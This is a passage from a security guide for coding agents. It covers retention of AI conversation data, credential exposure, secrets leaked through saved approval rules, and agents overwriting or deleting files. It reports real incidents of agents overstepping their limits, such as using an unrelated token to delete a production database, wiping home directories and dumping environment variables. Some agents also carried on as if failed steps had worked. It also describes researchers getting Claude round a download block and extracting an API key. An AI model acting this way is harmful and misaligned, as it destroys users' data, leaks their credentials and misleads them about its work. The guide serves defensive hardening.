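Deletion terms usually make an exception for legal duties, and that exception can cover a lot of data. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve data it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer ChatGPT conversations, including deleted and temporary ones, and the outputs of API customers without zero data retention.

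OpenAI's duty to preserve new data did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers or API customers with zero data retention. According to Mesh Intelligence, it also left out users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The duty ended after about four and a half months, and OpenAI went back to its normal 30-day deletion after 26 September 2025.

API outputs can be as sensitive as prompts, because a coding agent's replies often contain whole files. If a reply was due for deletion on 1 July 2025, OpenAI had to keep it for nearly three more months, even for customers who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

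Even after the preservation order ended, around 20 million of the logs kept under it were due to go to the newspaper's side, with identifying details removed and under a court order restricting their use. Mesh Intelligence suggests that these logs might include API prompts, but that is doubtful because the news headline it cites for the figure refers only to ChatGPT logs.

Zero data retention remained effective in this case, which is evidence that it offers more protection than a shorter deletion period would, because a company cannot hand over text it never stored. But a court could decide another case differently, and it could also demand that customers hand over the 30-day copy that the new systems leave in their cloud.

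### Transcripts on the user's own disk

Provider terms, including zero data retention, do not cover the copies that the agent makes locally. Many coding agents save each session so that the user can resume it later. Claude Code saves transcripts as plain text files under `~/.claude` and, by default, deletes them after about 30 days. Codex keeps its transcripts under `~/.codex`. These files can contain the user's requests, the model's replies, file contents and command output, so they may include a password that the agent printed.

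The example agent keeps its conversation only in memory, so the conversation disappears when the script ends. Copies can remain in the terminal window, and in a log if the user saves each request to inspect it. A backup program may copy a transcript to another disk or an online service, where it can outlast the original by years.

Any program running under the user's account can normally read these files, including the next agent. If the user starts an agent in the home directory and it searches for the name of a setting, it may find an old transcript that contains the setting's value. The agent then sends that value to its provider, which may be a different company from last time, and a new retention period begins.

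After a leak, the user can look for local copies with an ordinary search. Putting the leaked value in a file first avoids typing it on the command line, where the shell might save it in its history:

```sh
grep -rlFf leaked-value.txt ~/.claude ~/.codex
```

This prints only the names of matching files. It misses compressed copies and backups, and the user should delete `leaked-value.txt` afterwards.

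### One leaked file under two sets of terms

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. While looking for the database settings, it opens `.env` and reads the key to a payment service into the conversation. The model is an ordinary Claude model, nothing in the session triggers a safety flag, and Claude Code's local settings are the defaults. In one case the developer runs Claude Code with an API key under the default terms, and in the other the developer has signed in with a Pro subscription and left "Help improve Claude" on.

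| Copy | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's copy, API key | Exists | Due for deletion after 30 days | Gone, unless the law required Anthropic to keep it |
| Anthropic's copy, Pro login | Exists | Exists | Exists, and may remain until December 2031 |
| Training data, API key | None | None | None |
| Training data, Pro login | Possible later | Possible | Possible |
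| Transcript on the developer's disk | Exists | Due for deletion after about 30 days | Gone, unless the developer changed the setting |
| Backup of that disk | Likely, if backups run daily | Depends on the backup settings | Depends on the backup settings |

If Anthropic's systems had flagged the session, Anthropic could keep the API copy for two years instead of 30 days. With zero data retention, Anthropic would normally hold no copy after the first day, but the transcript and its backup would not change.

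The risk in the training row is the hardest to assess. A model is unlikely to repeat a random key that appeared in one conversation, and a provider may filter out keys before training. But nobody can reliably remove a single string from a model that has already learned it, so the developer can't correct the mistake by changing the setting a year later.

The developer has to replace the payment key in either case, because deleting a copy of the key doesn't stop it from working. Someone who copied it on the first day from the provider's logs, the laptop or a backup could still use it a year later, after every copy in the table had gone. The developer also can't check that the provider deleted its copy on time or that nobody read it first. Once the payment service cancels the old key, all the copies are harmless, including any that the developer doesn't know about.

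Retention terms matter more for information that the developer can't replace. If the same session had also included a customer's medical record or the plans for a merger, there would be nothing to cancel, and keeping that information for five years instead of 30 days would add real risk.

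## Credentials the agent holds and credentials it can reach

The example agent needs one credential, the API key that it sends to the model's provider with every request. It doesn't need the payment key from the last example, or most of the other passwords, tokens and key files on a developer's computer. With commands on, its ambient authority lets it reach many of them anyway, because development tools usually keep credentials where the user's account can read them. The common places are:

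- environment variables, which are named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts;
- SSH private keys, usually in the `.ssh` folder of the home directory;
- cloud profiles, the files in which the command-line programs for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds store a login;
- tokens for git hosts and package registries, which let a program fetch or publish code without asking for a password;
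- `.env` files, in the workspace and in every other project on the disk.

GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, analyzed 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through software packages. It counted 33,185 different secrets, an average of almost five per machine, though 59% of the machines were servers that automatically build and test code, not personal laptops.

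A coding agent can also misuse a credential it never reads. Many developers load their SSH key into a helper program called an SSH agent, which handles logins without revealing the key. A command the coding agent runs can then log in to a server without the key entering the model's context, so redacting secrets from requests doesn't prevent this misuse.

| Credential | What a thief could do with it | What limits the damage |
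|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Run up charges, and on some platforms reach stored files | A spending cap, a separate workspace at the provider |
| Database password in `.env` | Read, change or delete records | The database account's rights, and whether the database accepts outside connections |
| SSH key | Log in to servers as the user | A passphrase on the key, the rights of the account on the server |
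| Cloud access key | Anything from reading one folder to deleting a whole deployment | The permissions attached to the key |
| Git or package registry token | Copy private code, or publish altered code to other people | Restriction to one project, or to reading |

The model key is usually the least harmful of these to lose, but a thief may get more from it than free use of the model. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a study by the security company Check Point, tested what a stolen Anthropic key could give access to. Any key in a workspace on Anthropic's platform can access the files stored there, including those that colleagues uploaded. The platform blocks downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers had Claude copy one and were able to download the copy.

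Credentials that the agent can reach but does not hold can harm people who have never used the agent. Help Net Security's *Developer errors lead to long-term exposure of sensitive data in Git repos* (2024) describes a cloud token from a large healthcare company that could have let an attacker reach the company's internal store of software images and, from there, its customers. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports research by the security firm Wiz, which found a case where leaked tokens gave access to a thousand private AI models. Harm can also occur without an attacker. daily.dev summarizes an incident in which an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds, using an API token that was unrelated to its task and had far more permissions than it needed.

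### Keeping the agent's own key out of sight

The example agent can expose its own key even if nobody attacks it and the model makes no mistakes. The quickest way to supply the key is to write it into the script:

```sh
API_KEY="the-real-key"
```

If the user keeps the script in a project, the next commit may include it, and the agent may make that commit. *Stop AI Coding Agents From Leaking Secrets (.env, API keys, tokens)* (Cates) describes agents that save their progress with `git add -A`, which stages every new file that git isn't ignoring. The key isn't safe in a private repository either. GitGuardian found at least one plaintext secret in 35% of the private repositories it scanned (Help Net Security, *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later*, 2025).

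The script in the first section takes its key from a variable, which is better, but it passes the key to `curl` in the argument `-H "x-api-key: $API_KEY"`. The shell fills in the value before it starts `curl`. On a typical Linux machine, any user can list running programs with their full arguments, and so can read the key until the request finishes, which can take a minute or more with a slow model. On a single-user laptop, the larger risk is monitoring software that logs every program's arguments.

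Putting `export API_KEY=...` in a shell startup file gives the key to every program started from that shell, including the commands the model chooses, the project's tests and the installation scripts of any packages they fetch. Typing the key in front of the command that starts the agent limits it to that run, but usually leaves a copy in the shell's history.

Debugging can also print the key. `set -x` makes the shell print each command with its variables filled in, and `curl -v` shows the request headers. People paste this output into bug reports or save it to a log in the workspace, where the agent can read it. The key travels in a header, so saving `$body`, as suggested earlier for checking what the agent sends, doesn't record the key unless a command has already printed it.

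One change to the script avoids most of these leaks. `curl` can read its options from a file, so the user can put the address and the key there:

```text
url = "https://api.example.com/v1/messages"
header = "x-api-key: the-real-key"
header = "content-type: application/json"
```

The user saves this outside any project, for example as `~/.config/example-agent/curl.conf`, and runs `chmod 600` on it so that other ordinary accounts can't open it. The script then needs only the file's name. It can also start the model's commands with an almost empty environment:

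```sh
conf="$HOME/.config/example-agent/curl.conf"
reply=$(printf '%s' "$body" | curl -s -K "$conf" -d @-)

# Further down, in place of the old line that runs a command:
output=$(env -i HOME="$HOME" PATH="$PATH" sh -c "$command" 2>&1)
```

The key no longer appears in the script, the argument list, the environment or a `set -x` trace, although `curl -v` still prints it. `env -i` also withholds the user's other environment variables, so a test that needs a database password will fail until the user adds that variable to the line.

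The commands still run under the same account as the script, so they can open the configuration file. Large products have had a similar weakness. Microsoft (2026) examined the version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub. Claude Code could remove sensitive variables from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool had no such protection, and Linux makes a program's environment available as a file. Microsoft's researchers got the agent to read that file, which contained the API key. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128. A stronger solution is a broker, a separate process that holds the key and makes the request for the agent.

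Moving other credentials out of plain files helps in the same limited way. In notes on securing an agent setup, codeshrew (2026) recommends keeping SSH keys in the password manager 1Password, so that there is no key file to read. A command may still be able to use the keys while 1Password is unlocked. Another suggestion is to encrypt the secrets in a repository, but the example in the notes stores the decryption key in the user's home directory. Encryption then protects the secrets from someone who copies the repository, but not from an agent with a shell on that computer.

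### Passwords in saved approvals

Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands, and one of the possible answers is "Yes, and don't ask again". It then saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file inside the project folder. Some rules are patterns, while others record the exact command. A file with one of each could look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
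      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=made-up-password psql -h db.example.com)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule allows any command that begins with `npm test`. The second one contains a database password in plain text.

In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported finding 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 public GitHub repositories. Of these, 1,122, or about 1.1%, held at least one real secret. Together they held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords, 122 high-privilege keys for the database service Supabase, 43 SSH logins and 23 Amazon cloud keys. The fullest account of these counts is iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*.

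The headline figure of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories comes from a wider search that also covered older versions of the file, a shared settings file that teams commit on purpose, and saved chat transcripts. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* does not separate this count from the narrower one. Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked, although one organization it contacted confirmed that its key had been live.

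The risk grows with use because each saved command adds to the file. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one in ten files larger than 8 KB contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes.

Claude Code tries to keep the file out of git by adding it to the user's personal ignore list, which stays on one computer. Apiiro's report, quoted by Cybernews, notes that this list doesn't cover a folder that becomes a repository later, a clone on another machine or a file that someone has already committed. A line in the project's own `.gitignore` would be copied with the project, but Claude Code doesn't add one.

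Apiiro traced a real secret in the current file in 1,105 repositories. In 539 of them, a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed that file. The agent therefore took part in nearly half the cases, but a co-author line doesn't show who decided to include the file or whether that commit added the secret. More generally, AI CERTs reports that in GitGuardian's 2025 figures, 3.2% of the commits Claude Code co-authored leaked a secret, against a baseline of 1.5%. The gap may partly reflect the kinds of projects people use the agent for.

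Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News that Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the leaks. He argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code sets the file to be ignored when it creates one. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret inside a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes, which is evidence against his argument. People could still have created the files by hand before Claude Code added rules to them, but the gaps in the ignore list explain the leaks without assuming that so many people did so.

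GitGuardian's own count gives a better idea of how many of the credentials worked. GitGuardian found 31,088 different credentials in everything pushed to GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026, including files since removed. Of these, 5,343 (about 17%) worked when GitGuardian detected them. Monthly leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, before Apiiro published, and GitGuardian doesn't know what caused the drop.

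Credentials also leak through channels other than Git. In April, Lakera, a security company owned by Check Point, searched about 46,500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, for the same settings file. It found the file in 428 packages, and 33 of the files held live credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). GitGuardian found 613 more secrets in public Docker images, which are ready-to-run software packages. One Cloudflare token appeared in 559 versions of a single image, so deleting it from the project would have left those copies in place.

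Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and, according to Cornelißen, said that only Claude Code saves the full command by default. Users of other agents still put secrets in files that they later publish. Apiiro also found secrets in agents' memory files and deployment notes. Radware's *The New .env* reports that hundreds of public projects have live keys in the instruction files developers write to guide agents.

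The example agent doesn't save approvals. An author who adds this feature should store the approval list outside the workspace and avoid saving complete commands. The script could instead save a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of each approved command. It could then check new commands against the saved hashes without storing any passwords, but the user could no longer read the list to see what it allows.

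### Why the scanners missed them

Secret scanners search files for text that looks like a credential. Apiiro ran two popular ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog 643, so each missed at least four files in ten. Together they caught 907 and missed 215.

Like the pattern-based redaction described earlier, the scanners look for known formats, according to Apiiro, so they can miss a password in a command, which may just be an ordinary word after `PGPASSWORD=`. A scanner could treat anything in that position as a secret, but it would then also flag placeholders and test passwords, and people tend to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. The problem extends well beyond agents. More than half of the leaks GitGuardian detected for its 2025 report were credentials without a standard format.

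Endor Labs notes that scanning only a repository's default branch misses secrets in the history. Apiiro searched more widely and found many there.

It is better to catch a secret before it leaves the computer, and to use ordinary code to do it. GitHub (2026) offers a scan inside coding agents, in preview since March, that runs when the user asks the agent to check for secrets. Sonar, which sells a competing product, argues that detection should not depend on the model that is about to send the text. The advice is self-interested but sound, since a model can fail to request a check. A git hook, a script that git runs before each commit, doesn't depend on the model to start it, although an agent with a shell can still switch it off.

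Blocking the settings file by name works whatever the password looks like. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains how paying customers can reject any push that adds the file. The rule doesn't check changes to a file that git already tracks, so a team has to remove existing copies first.

### A missing configuration file

An agent can also expose passwords while trying to solve an ordinary problem. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, and the leaked credentials included production passwords and HR tokens.

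Some of this rests on the assistant's own account, and a model can give a fluent but wrong description of its earlier actions. In principle, though, the sequence is easy to reproduce with the example agent. The model issues a command to read `config.yml`, and the command returns "No such file". The model then runs `env`, a reasonable next step because the program may take its settings from the environment. The output contains the missing setting, along with every password and token in the user's shell environment, and the script sends all of it to the provider in the next request.

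The model needed only the names of the variables, which this command prints without their values:

```sh
awk 'BEGIN { for (name in ENVIRON) print name }'
```

The author could put that command in the agent's fixed instructions, which would probably prevent some leaks, but the model could still ignore it. A warning that the user gives only in conversation is normally lost when a new session starts. Starting commands with `env -i` works every time because it empties the environment, leaving no values to print. Some harnesses also let users forbid their tools to open `.env` files. The security company Knostic recommends this but warns that it is "not guaranteed".

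### Keys sent to the wrong server

The original example agent sends its key to whatever address is in `API_URL`. Suppose its author changes it to load settings from the project's `.env` file. Anyone who can edit the repository can then set `API_URL` to a server they control, and the script will send that server the listing, the user's request and the key. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it only protects the data on its way to that server.

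Claude Code had a fault of this kind until December 2025. A project can include a settings file shared by everyone on a team, and that file could change the address for all API requests. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a project before it starts work there. Donenfeld and Vanunu routed its requests through a proxy and found that it sent some before the user had answered. Every request carried the full API key, so starting Claude Code in a hostile project was enough to expose it. The early requests also seemed to include file names and recent commit messages.

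Check Point reported the fault on 28 October 2025. Two months later, Anthropic fixed it by blocking all API requests until the user accepts the project. GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), notes that users with automatic updates already had the fix and advises everyone else to update. Donenfeld and Vanunu demonstrated the problem in their own tests and reported no thefts from real users.

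The fix still depends on the user's answer. Someone who accepts a project without looking at its settings may send the key to the wrong address, and nobody is there to answer when a scheduled job starts the agent. A small agent can avoid the question by never taking its API address from a project. The `curl.conf` file above does this by keeping the address and key together in the user's home directory, and a user with several providers can keep one file for each. The script should also not tell `curl` to follow redirects, because `curl` would send a custom header such as `x-api-key` to the new address too.

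### Limiting what a stolen key can do

None of these measures is certain to work, so it makes sense to choose credentials that would do little harm if they leaked. Giving each tool its own model key is the easiest step. If the example agent has its own key, the provider's usage page shows what that key has spent, and the user can cancel it without breaking anything else. However, the key gives a thief as much access as a shared one would. On Anthropic's platform, the key should also be in its own workspace, because otherwise it gives access to files that other tools have stored.

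A spending cap limits the bill. If a thief uses $20 of model time an hour from Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, the cost is $1,200. A cap of $50 would stop the thief after two and a half hours, though it would also stop the user's own work. An alert that only sends an email doesn't stop the spending. A cap also doesn't protect stored files.

Short-lived credentials are useful because people rarely cancel long-lived ones after a leak. In its 2025 report, GitGuardian said that 70% of the secrets it had found leaked in 2022 still worked. A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a repository the next day, but it gives less protection against malware that uses it immediately. The computer also needs a login to obtain new tokens, and a thief who copies that login can keep requesting them.

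Narrow scope is the most effective of these limits for credentials that an agent happens to reach. A git token can be restricted to one repository, and a database account to reading a test copy. In the nine-second deletion, a token without permission to delete databases would have prevented the loss, whatever the model's output. Restricting credentials takes work, though, and some services offer only one key that can do everything. An agent that has to change a database still needs a credential that can damage it.

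Secrets managers, which store credentials centrally and hand them out when a program needs them, make it easier to use credentials that are short-lived and narrow in scope. People can still copy a secret from the manager into code. GitGuardian found leaked secrets in 5.1% of 2,584 repositories that used a manager, slightly more than the 4.6% for GitHub overall. Projects with a manager probably have more secrets to leak, so this doesn't mean managers cause leaks.

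Once a credential has leaked, the user should replace it before cleaning anything up, as Apiiro also advises, because deleting the file leaves the secret in git history, forks and clones. Rewriting the history is not enough either, because the security company Aqua found that code-hosting services can keep overwritten commits accessible. Aqua also found that scanners that read only an ordinary clone miss almost 18% of secrets. A public archive also logs commits that people have tried to erase. According to tl;dr sec, the researcher Sharon Brizinov searched those commits back to 2020 and found secrets that earned $25,000 in bug bounties.

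To replace a key on most services, the user creates a new one, switches every program that used the old key, and then cancels the old key. If there is any sign of misuse, it is safer to cancel first and accept the outage. Replacement is much quicker when each program has its own key, since a key shared by six programs has to be changed in six places. Replacing a key can't undo what a thief has already done. An intruder with an administrator's cloud key may have created another login that keeps working after the old key is cancelled, so the user also has to check the service's access log and list of accounts.

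## Overwritten and deleted files when nobody is attacking

Even without an attacker, one misnamed field in the model's reply is enough to make the example agent destroy a file. This can be harder to recover from than a leaked key, which the user can replace, because there may be no other copy of the file.

An unintended overwrite destroys content the user wanted to keep, unlike a bad edit, which the user can undo. Suppose the agent replaces `parser.py` with a worse version. If the user had just committed the old version to git, they can restore it with one command and lose only a few minutes. If they had worked on the file all morning without committing, they lose the morning's work. The harm from an overwrite or a deletion therefore depends on which other copies existed at that moment.

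### Four ways to change a file

Coding agents change existing files in four main ways.

| Method | What it assumes | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | The model has seen the current file and reproduces all of it | Passages go missing or change, and newer edits disappear |
| Exact text replacement | The old passage occurs once, exactly as the model quotes it | Nothing matches, so nothing changes |
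| Patch | The lines around each change are still the same | The patch doesn't fit, or it fits similar code elsewhere |
| Shell command | The command does what the model expects on this machine | Anything from an empty file to a deleted folder |

The example agent writes whole files, which is the easiest method to program. This is a poor way to change a long file, because the model has to retype every line that should stay the same and doesn't always do so accurately. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on file-management tasks, some of which involved moving a function from one file to another. Two open-source agents, OpenHands and smolagents, altered the function's code or documentation in 10.5% to 38% of cases, depending on the agent and the model.

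Exact text replacement lets a model edit a file without retyping all of it. In Willison's small agent, the model supplies an old passage and a new one. The old passage must match the file exactly, including spaces, and must appear only once unless the model asks to replace every occurrence. If the passage doesn't match, the tool leaves the file unchanged. After an edit, the tool returns a diff, a list of the lines removed and added, so the model can check the change.

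Both Willison's agent and pi also have a tool that writes whole files. Pi's instructions, which Zechner published in full, tell the model to use it only for new files or complete rewrites, but the tool will still replace an existing file if the model calls it on one.

A patch lists the lines to remove and add, with a few unchanged lines around them to mark the place. If part of a patch doesn't match the file, `git apply` rejects the whole patch by default, while the older `patch` program applies whichever parts match, which can leave a change across several files half done.

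After a patch fails, the model may also try a riskier edit. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes reports of the model deleting a file and creating it again after a failed patch. This gives the correct result if both steps finish, but the file is lost if the user interrupts the agent between them or the second step fails.

Shell commands are the hardest to check because the harness can inspect only the command's text. Some mistakes look harmless even to an experienced reader. For example, `sort names.txt > names.txt` appears to sort the file in place, but it normally leaves the file empty because the shell clears `names.txt` before `sort` reads it.

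### How the example agent loses a file

The same behavior affects the line that writes files in the example agent:

```sh
printf '%s' "$text" | jq -r '.content' > "$path"
```

When the shell reaches `>`, it opens the file and empties it before `jq` produces any text. If the disk is full, the old content is already gone and the new content doesn't fit.

The example agent at least has the model's reply by then. Many shorter scripts send the request and write the result in one line:

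```sh
curl -s -K "$conf" -d @request.json |
  jq -r '.content[0].text' > parser.py
```

Here the shell empties `parser.py` before `curl` receives a response. If the network is down, `curl` returns nothing, `jq` prints nothing, and the file stays empty. If the provider returns an error message, perhaps because the account has reached its limit, the message is valid JSON but has no `content` field. `jq` prints `null` for a missing field, so `parser.py` contains only that word. In both cases `jq` reports success.

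The example agent doesn't write anything unless the reply contains a path, which prevents both of these failures. But if the model returns a correct path and puts the new text in a field called `contents` instead of `content`, the script still replaces the file's text with the word `null`.

Every request also sets a maximum length for the reply, which a long file can exceed. The model stops at that limit, even in the middle of a line. If `parser.py` has 600 lines of about 12 tokens each, the model needs about 7,200 tokens to return all of it. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it returns about 341 lines, and the other 259 are missing.

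The example agent's use of JSON happens to protect it from truncated replies. A reply that stops early has no closing quote or bracket, so `jq` can't read it, `$path` stays empty and the script writes nothing. A script that asks the model for the bare file doesn't have this protection. The first 341 lines of a Python program may run without an error until something calls a function from the missing part.

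A larger harness can lose the protection if it reads incomplete JSON on purpose. Zechner's library does this so that the user can watch a file appear while the model is still writing it. It also returns partial results when the user cancels a request, with a note that the request was aborted. Partial output is fine to display, as long as the harness doesn't save any of it before the call is complete.

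Sometimes the reply is complete and the file still isn't. The model may return the part it changed and put a comment in place of the rest:

```python
# ... rest of the file unchanged ...
```

When people explain a code change to each other, they use a comment to stand for the code they leave out, and the reader knows to keep that code. The example agent saves the comment in place of the code. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found public reports of coding agents replacing source files with placeholders, cutting files to zero bytes and replacing real data with invented data.

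The example agent has a worse problem when commands are off, because it sends the model only file names. If a user asks it to "add a verbose option to the parser", the model receives the name `parser.py` but none of the code in it. Some models would ask to see the file, but others would write a plausible parser with a verbose option, and the script would save that over the real one.

Finally, the file may have changed since the model read it. Suppose the agent reads `parser.py` at 10:00, the user fixes a bug and saves the file at 10:01, and the agent writes its own version at 10:03. That version is based on the 10:00 file, so the fix disappears without an error message. Exact text replacement would have kept the fix if it was in a different part of the file from the agent's edit.

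OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to try destructive actions when they encountered the user's edits. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting changes, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. It also added instructions to the Codex program telling the model to ask the user about such conflicts. The training should make the problem rarer, but the model can't protect an edit that is missing from its input, as in the 10:03 example.

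### Losses in practice

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Its move commands then overwrote all but one of the files, and attempts to recover them failed.

Moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist usually renames the file to the folder's name. The next file moved there gets the same name and replaces the first. A harness can reduce this risk by returning each command's exit status, a number that shows whether the command succeeded. The example agent returns only the output, so the model can detect a failure only from the error message. Adding a slash after the folder's name also helps on Linux, because `mv report.txt new-folder/` fails if the folder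 is missing.

A year later, developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was deleting files, and Techzine reported that the losses included entire production databases. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox or automatic review (quoted in Willison, 2026). By his account, the model tried to point the `HOME` variable, which holds the path of the user's home directory, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the home directory by mistake.

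Sottiaux didn't give the exact commands, but the example agent could easily make a similar error. It starts a new shell for every command, so a variable that the model sets in one command has its old value again in the next. If the model sets `HOME` to a temporary folder and then, in a later command, tries to clean up by deleting the folder `HOME` points to, it deletes the user's real files. A fixed instruction that variables don't carry over between commands might help, and so would having the harness create and delete the temporary folder.

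The nine-second database deletion mentioned in the previous section happened to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, dates it to 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment (a test copy of the service) when a credential didn't match. The agent looked for another token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database at Railway, the company that hosted the service.

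PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports.

Crane and Railway disagree about some of the causes. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted and that the deletion destroyed the backups because Railway kept them on the same volume. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. He also says that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.

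They agree that the API deleted the volume immediately. A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has now added that delay to the API. The delay would have prevented most of the damage whoever is right about the tokens, because it doesn't depend on the agent or the user being careful.

Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands the user hadn't requested. The model wrote this later, in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence about why the deletion happened. If the rules were in its instructions, as Crane says, they weren't enough to prevent the deletion.

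### How often agents destroy data

The available figures measure quite different things, and none of them is a rate for everyday use.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports about 13 harnesses, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Among the 207 reports that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, unwanted writes accounted for 44%, deletions for 39% and leaks for 17%. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project.

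Among the losses where reports showed whether the user recovered the data, 40% were at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial work to reverse, and 31% were easy to reverse. Where the agent's reaction was known, it continued as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, so the absence of an error message is weak evidence that the files are intact.

These percentages cover only the incidents that people chose to report. Somebody who loses a home directory is more likely to write about it than somebody who restores one file, so 40% is probably too high for agent mistakes in general. Report counts also don't show which product is safest, because popular products will have more reports.

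Do and colleagues ran controlled tests, comparing the files in a repository before and after each task and counting any deletion that the task didn't call for. In file-management tasks, OpenHands and smolagents made at least one such deletion in 8% to 24% of cases. In tasks that only involved writing code, the rate was at most 0.5% for these two agents and two others.

The higher figures need careful interpretation because one task asks the agent to find and remove the file that doesn't belong in a folder, and picking the wrong file probably counted as an unrequested deletion. The models tested were also well behind the current ones. They were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen Coder. The difference between the two groups of tasks is more useful than the exact numbers, because it suggests that the risk comes mostly from requests to move, tidy or remove things.

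Vague requests add to the risk. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful actions by coding agents, gives "prepare the directory for a clean run" as a realistic request that an agent could interpret too broadly. The user may want the agent to remove only old output files, but the agent might delete every file that didn't come with the program. Zhong and colleagues attribute 50 of their 290 reports at least partly to an agent that understood the task but went too far. In one, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code.

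OpenAI has published a much lower rate for its own models. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, cites a system card that reports destructive behavior in internal simulations at rates of 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. If Sol's rate is per task, it means about one task in 5,300, so a company whose agents do 1,000 tasks a day could expect one such action roughly every five days. The increase also shows that a newer model isn't necessarily safer. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions. This claim is based on the company's own test, which covered browsing and office work.

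### Safer writes

Do and colleagues argue that these are mostly faults in how agents use their tools, and that better prompts alone won't fix them. Giving the agents guidelines and purpose-built tools reduced the average rate across all 11 kinds of misbehavior by 52% for smolagents and 32% for OpenHands. They tested the two measures together, so it's unclear how much the tools contributed. For file writes, though, the case for changing the tool is strong, because ordinary code can catch most of the failures described above.

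The example agent needs about ten extra lines. The first change is to read files for the model itself, as section two suggested for other reasons, and to record a hash of each one:

```sh
seen=$(sha256sum "$path")
```

An agent that works on several files needs one hash for each. If the model hasn't read a file, `$seen` stays empty. The script can then replace the old request and the old write with these lines:

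```sh
reply=$(printf '%s' "$body" | curl -sS --fail -K "$conf" -d @-) || exit 1
stop=$(printf '%s' "$reply" | jq -r '.stop_reason')
[ "$stop" = end_turn ] || exit 1

# The script takes $text and $path from the reply, as before.
tmp=$(mktemp "$(dirname "$path")/.agent.XXXXXX") || exit 1
trap 'rm -f "$tmp"' EXIT
if [ -e "$path" ]; then cp -p "$path" "$tmp" || exit 1; fi
printf '%s' "$text" | jq -ej '.content | strings' > "$tmp" || exit 1

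diff -uN "$path" "$tmp"
[ "$(sha256sum "$path" 2>/dev/null)" = "$seen" ] || exit 1
mv "$tmp" "$path"
```

**The script checks that the reply is complete.** With `--fail`, `curl` reports an error if the provider returns one, and the script stops. The script then checks why the model stopped. In Anthropic's API, `end_turn` means the model finished its answer, and `max_tokens` means it reached the length limit. Other providers use different names, and an agent that uses Anthropic's built-in format for tool calls should expect `tool_use` instead. The `jq` line accepts `content` only if it is text, so a missing field no longer becomes the word `null`.

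The script copies the old file to a temporary file in the same folder, replaces the copy's contents with the new text, and then uses `mv` to give the copy the old file's name. If anything fails before the rename, the original is untouched. The rename happens in a single step, so another program reads either the complete old file or the complete new one. This works only if both files are on the same disk partition, which is why the temporary file isn't in `/tmp`. Copying the old file keeps its permissions, so if the user has made it read-only, the copy is read-only too and the script can't replace the original.

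The new file can still be lost if the power fails before the system writes it to disk. Renaming also behaves differently from `>` when the path is a link to another file, which the next section covers.

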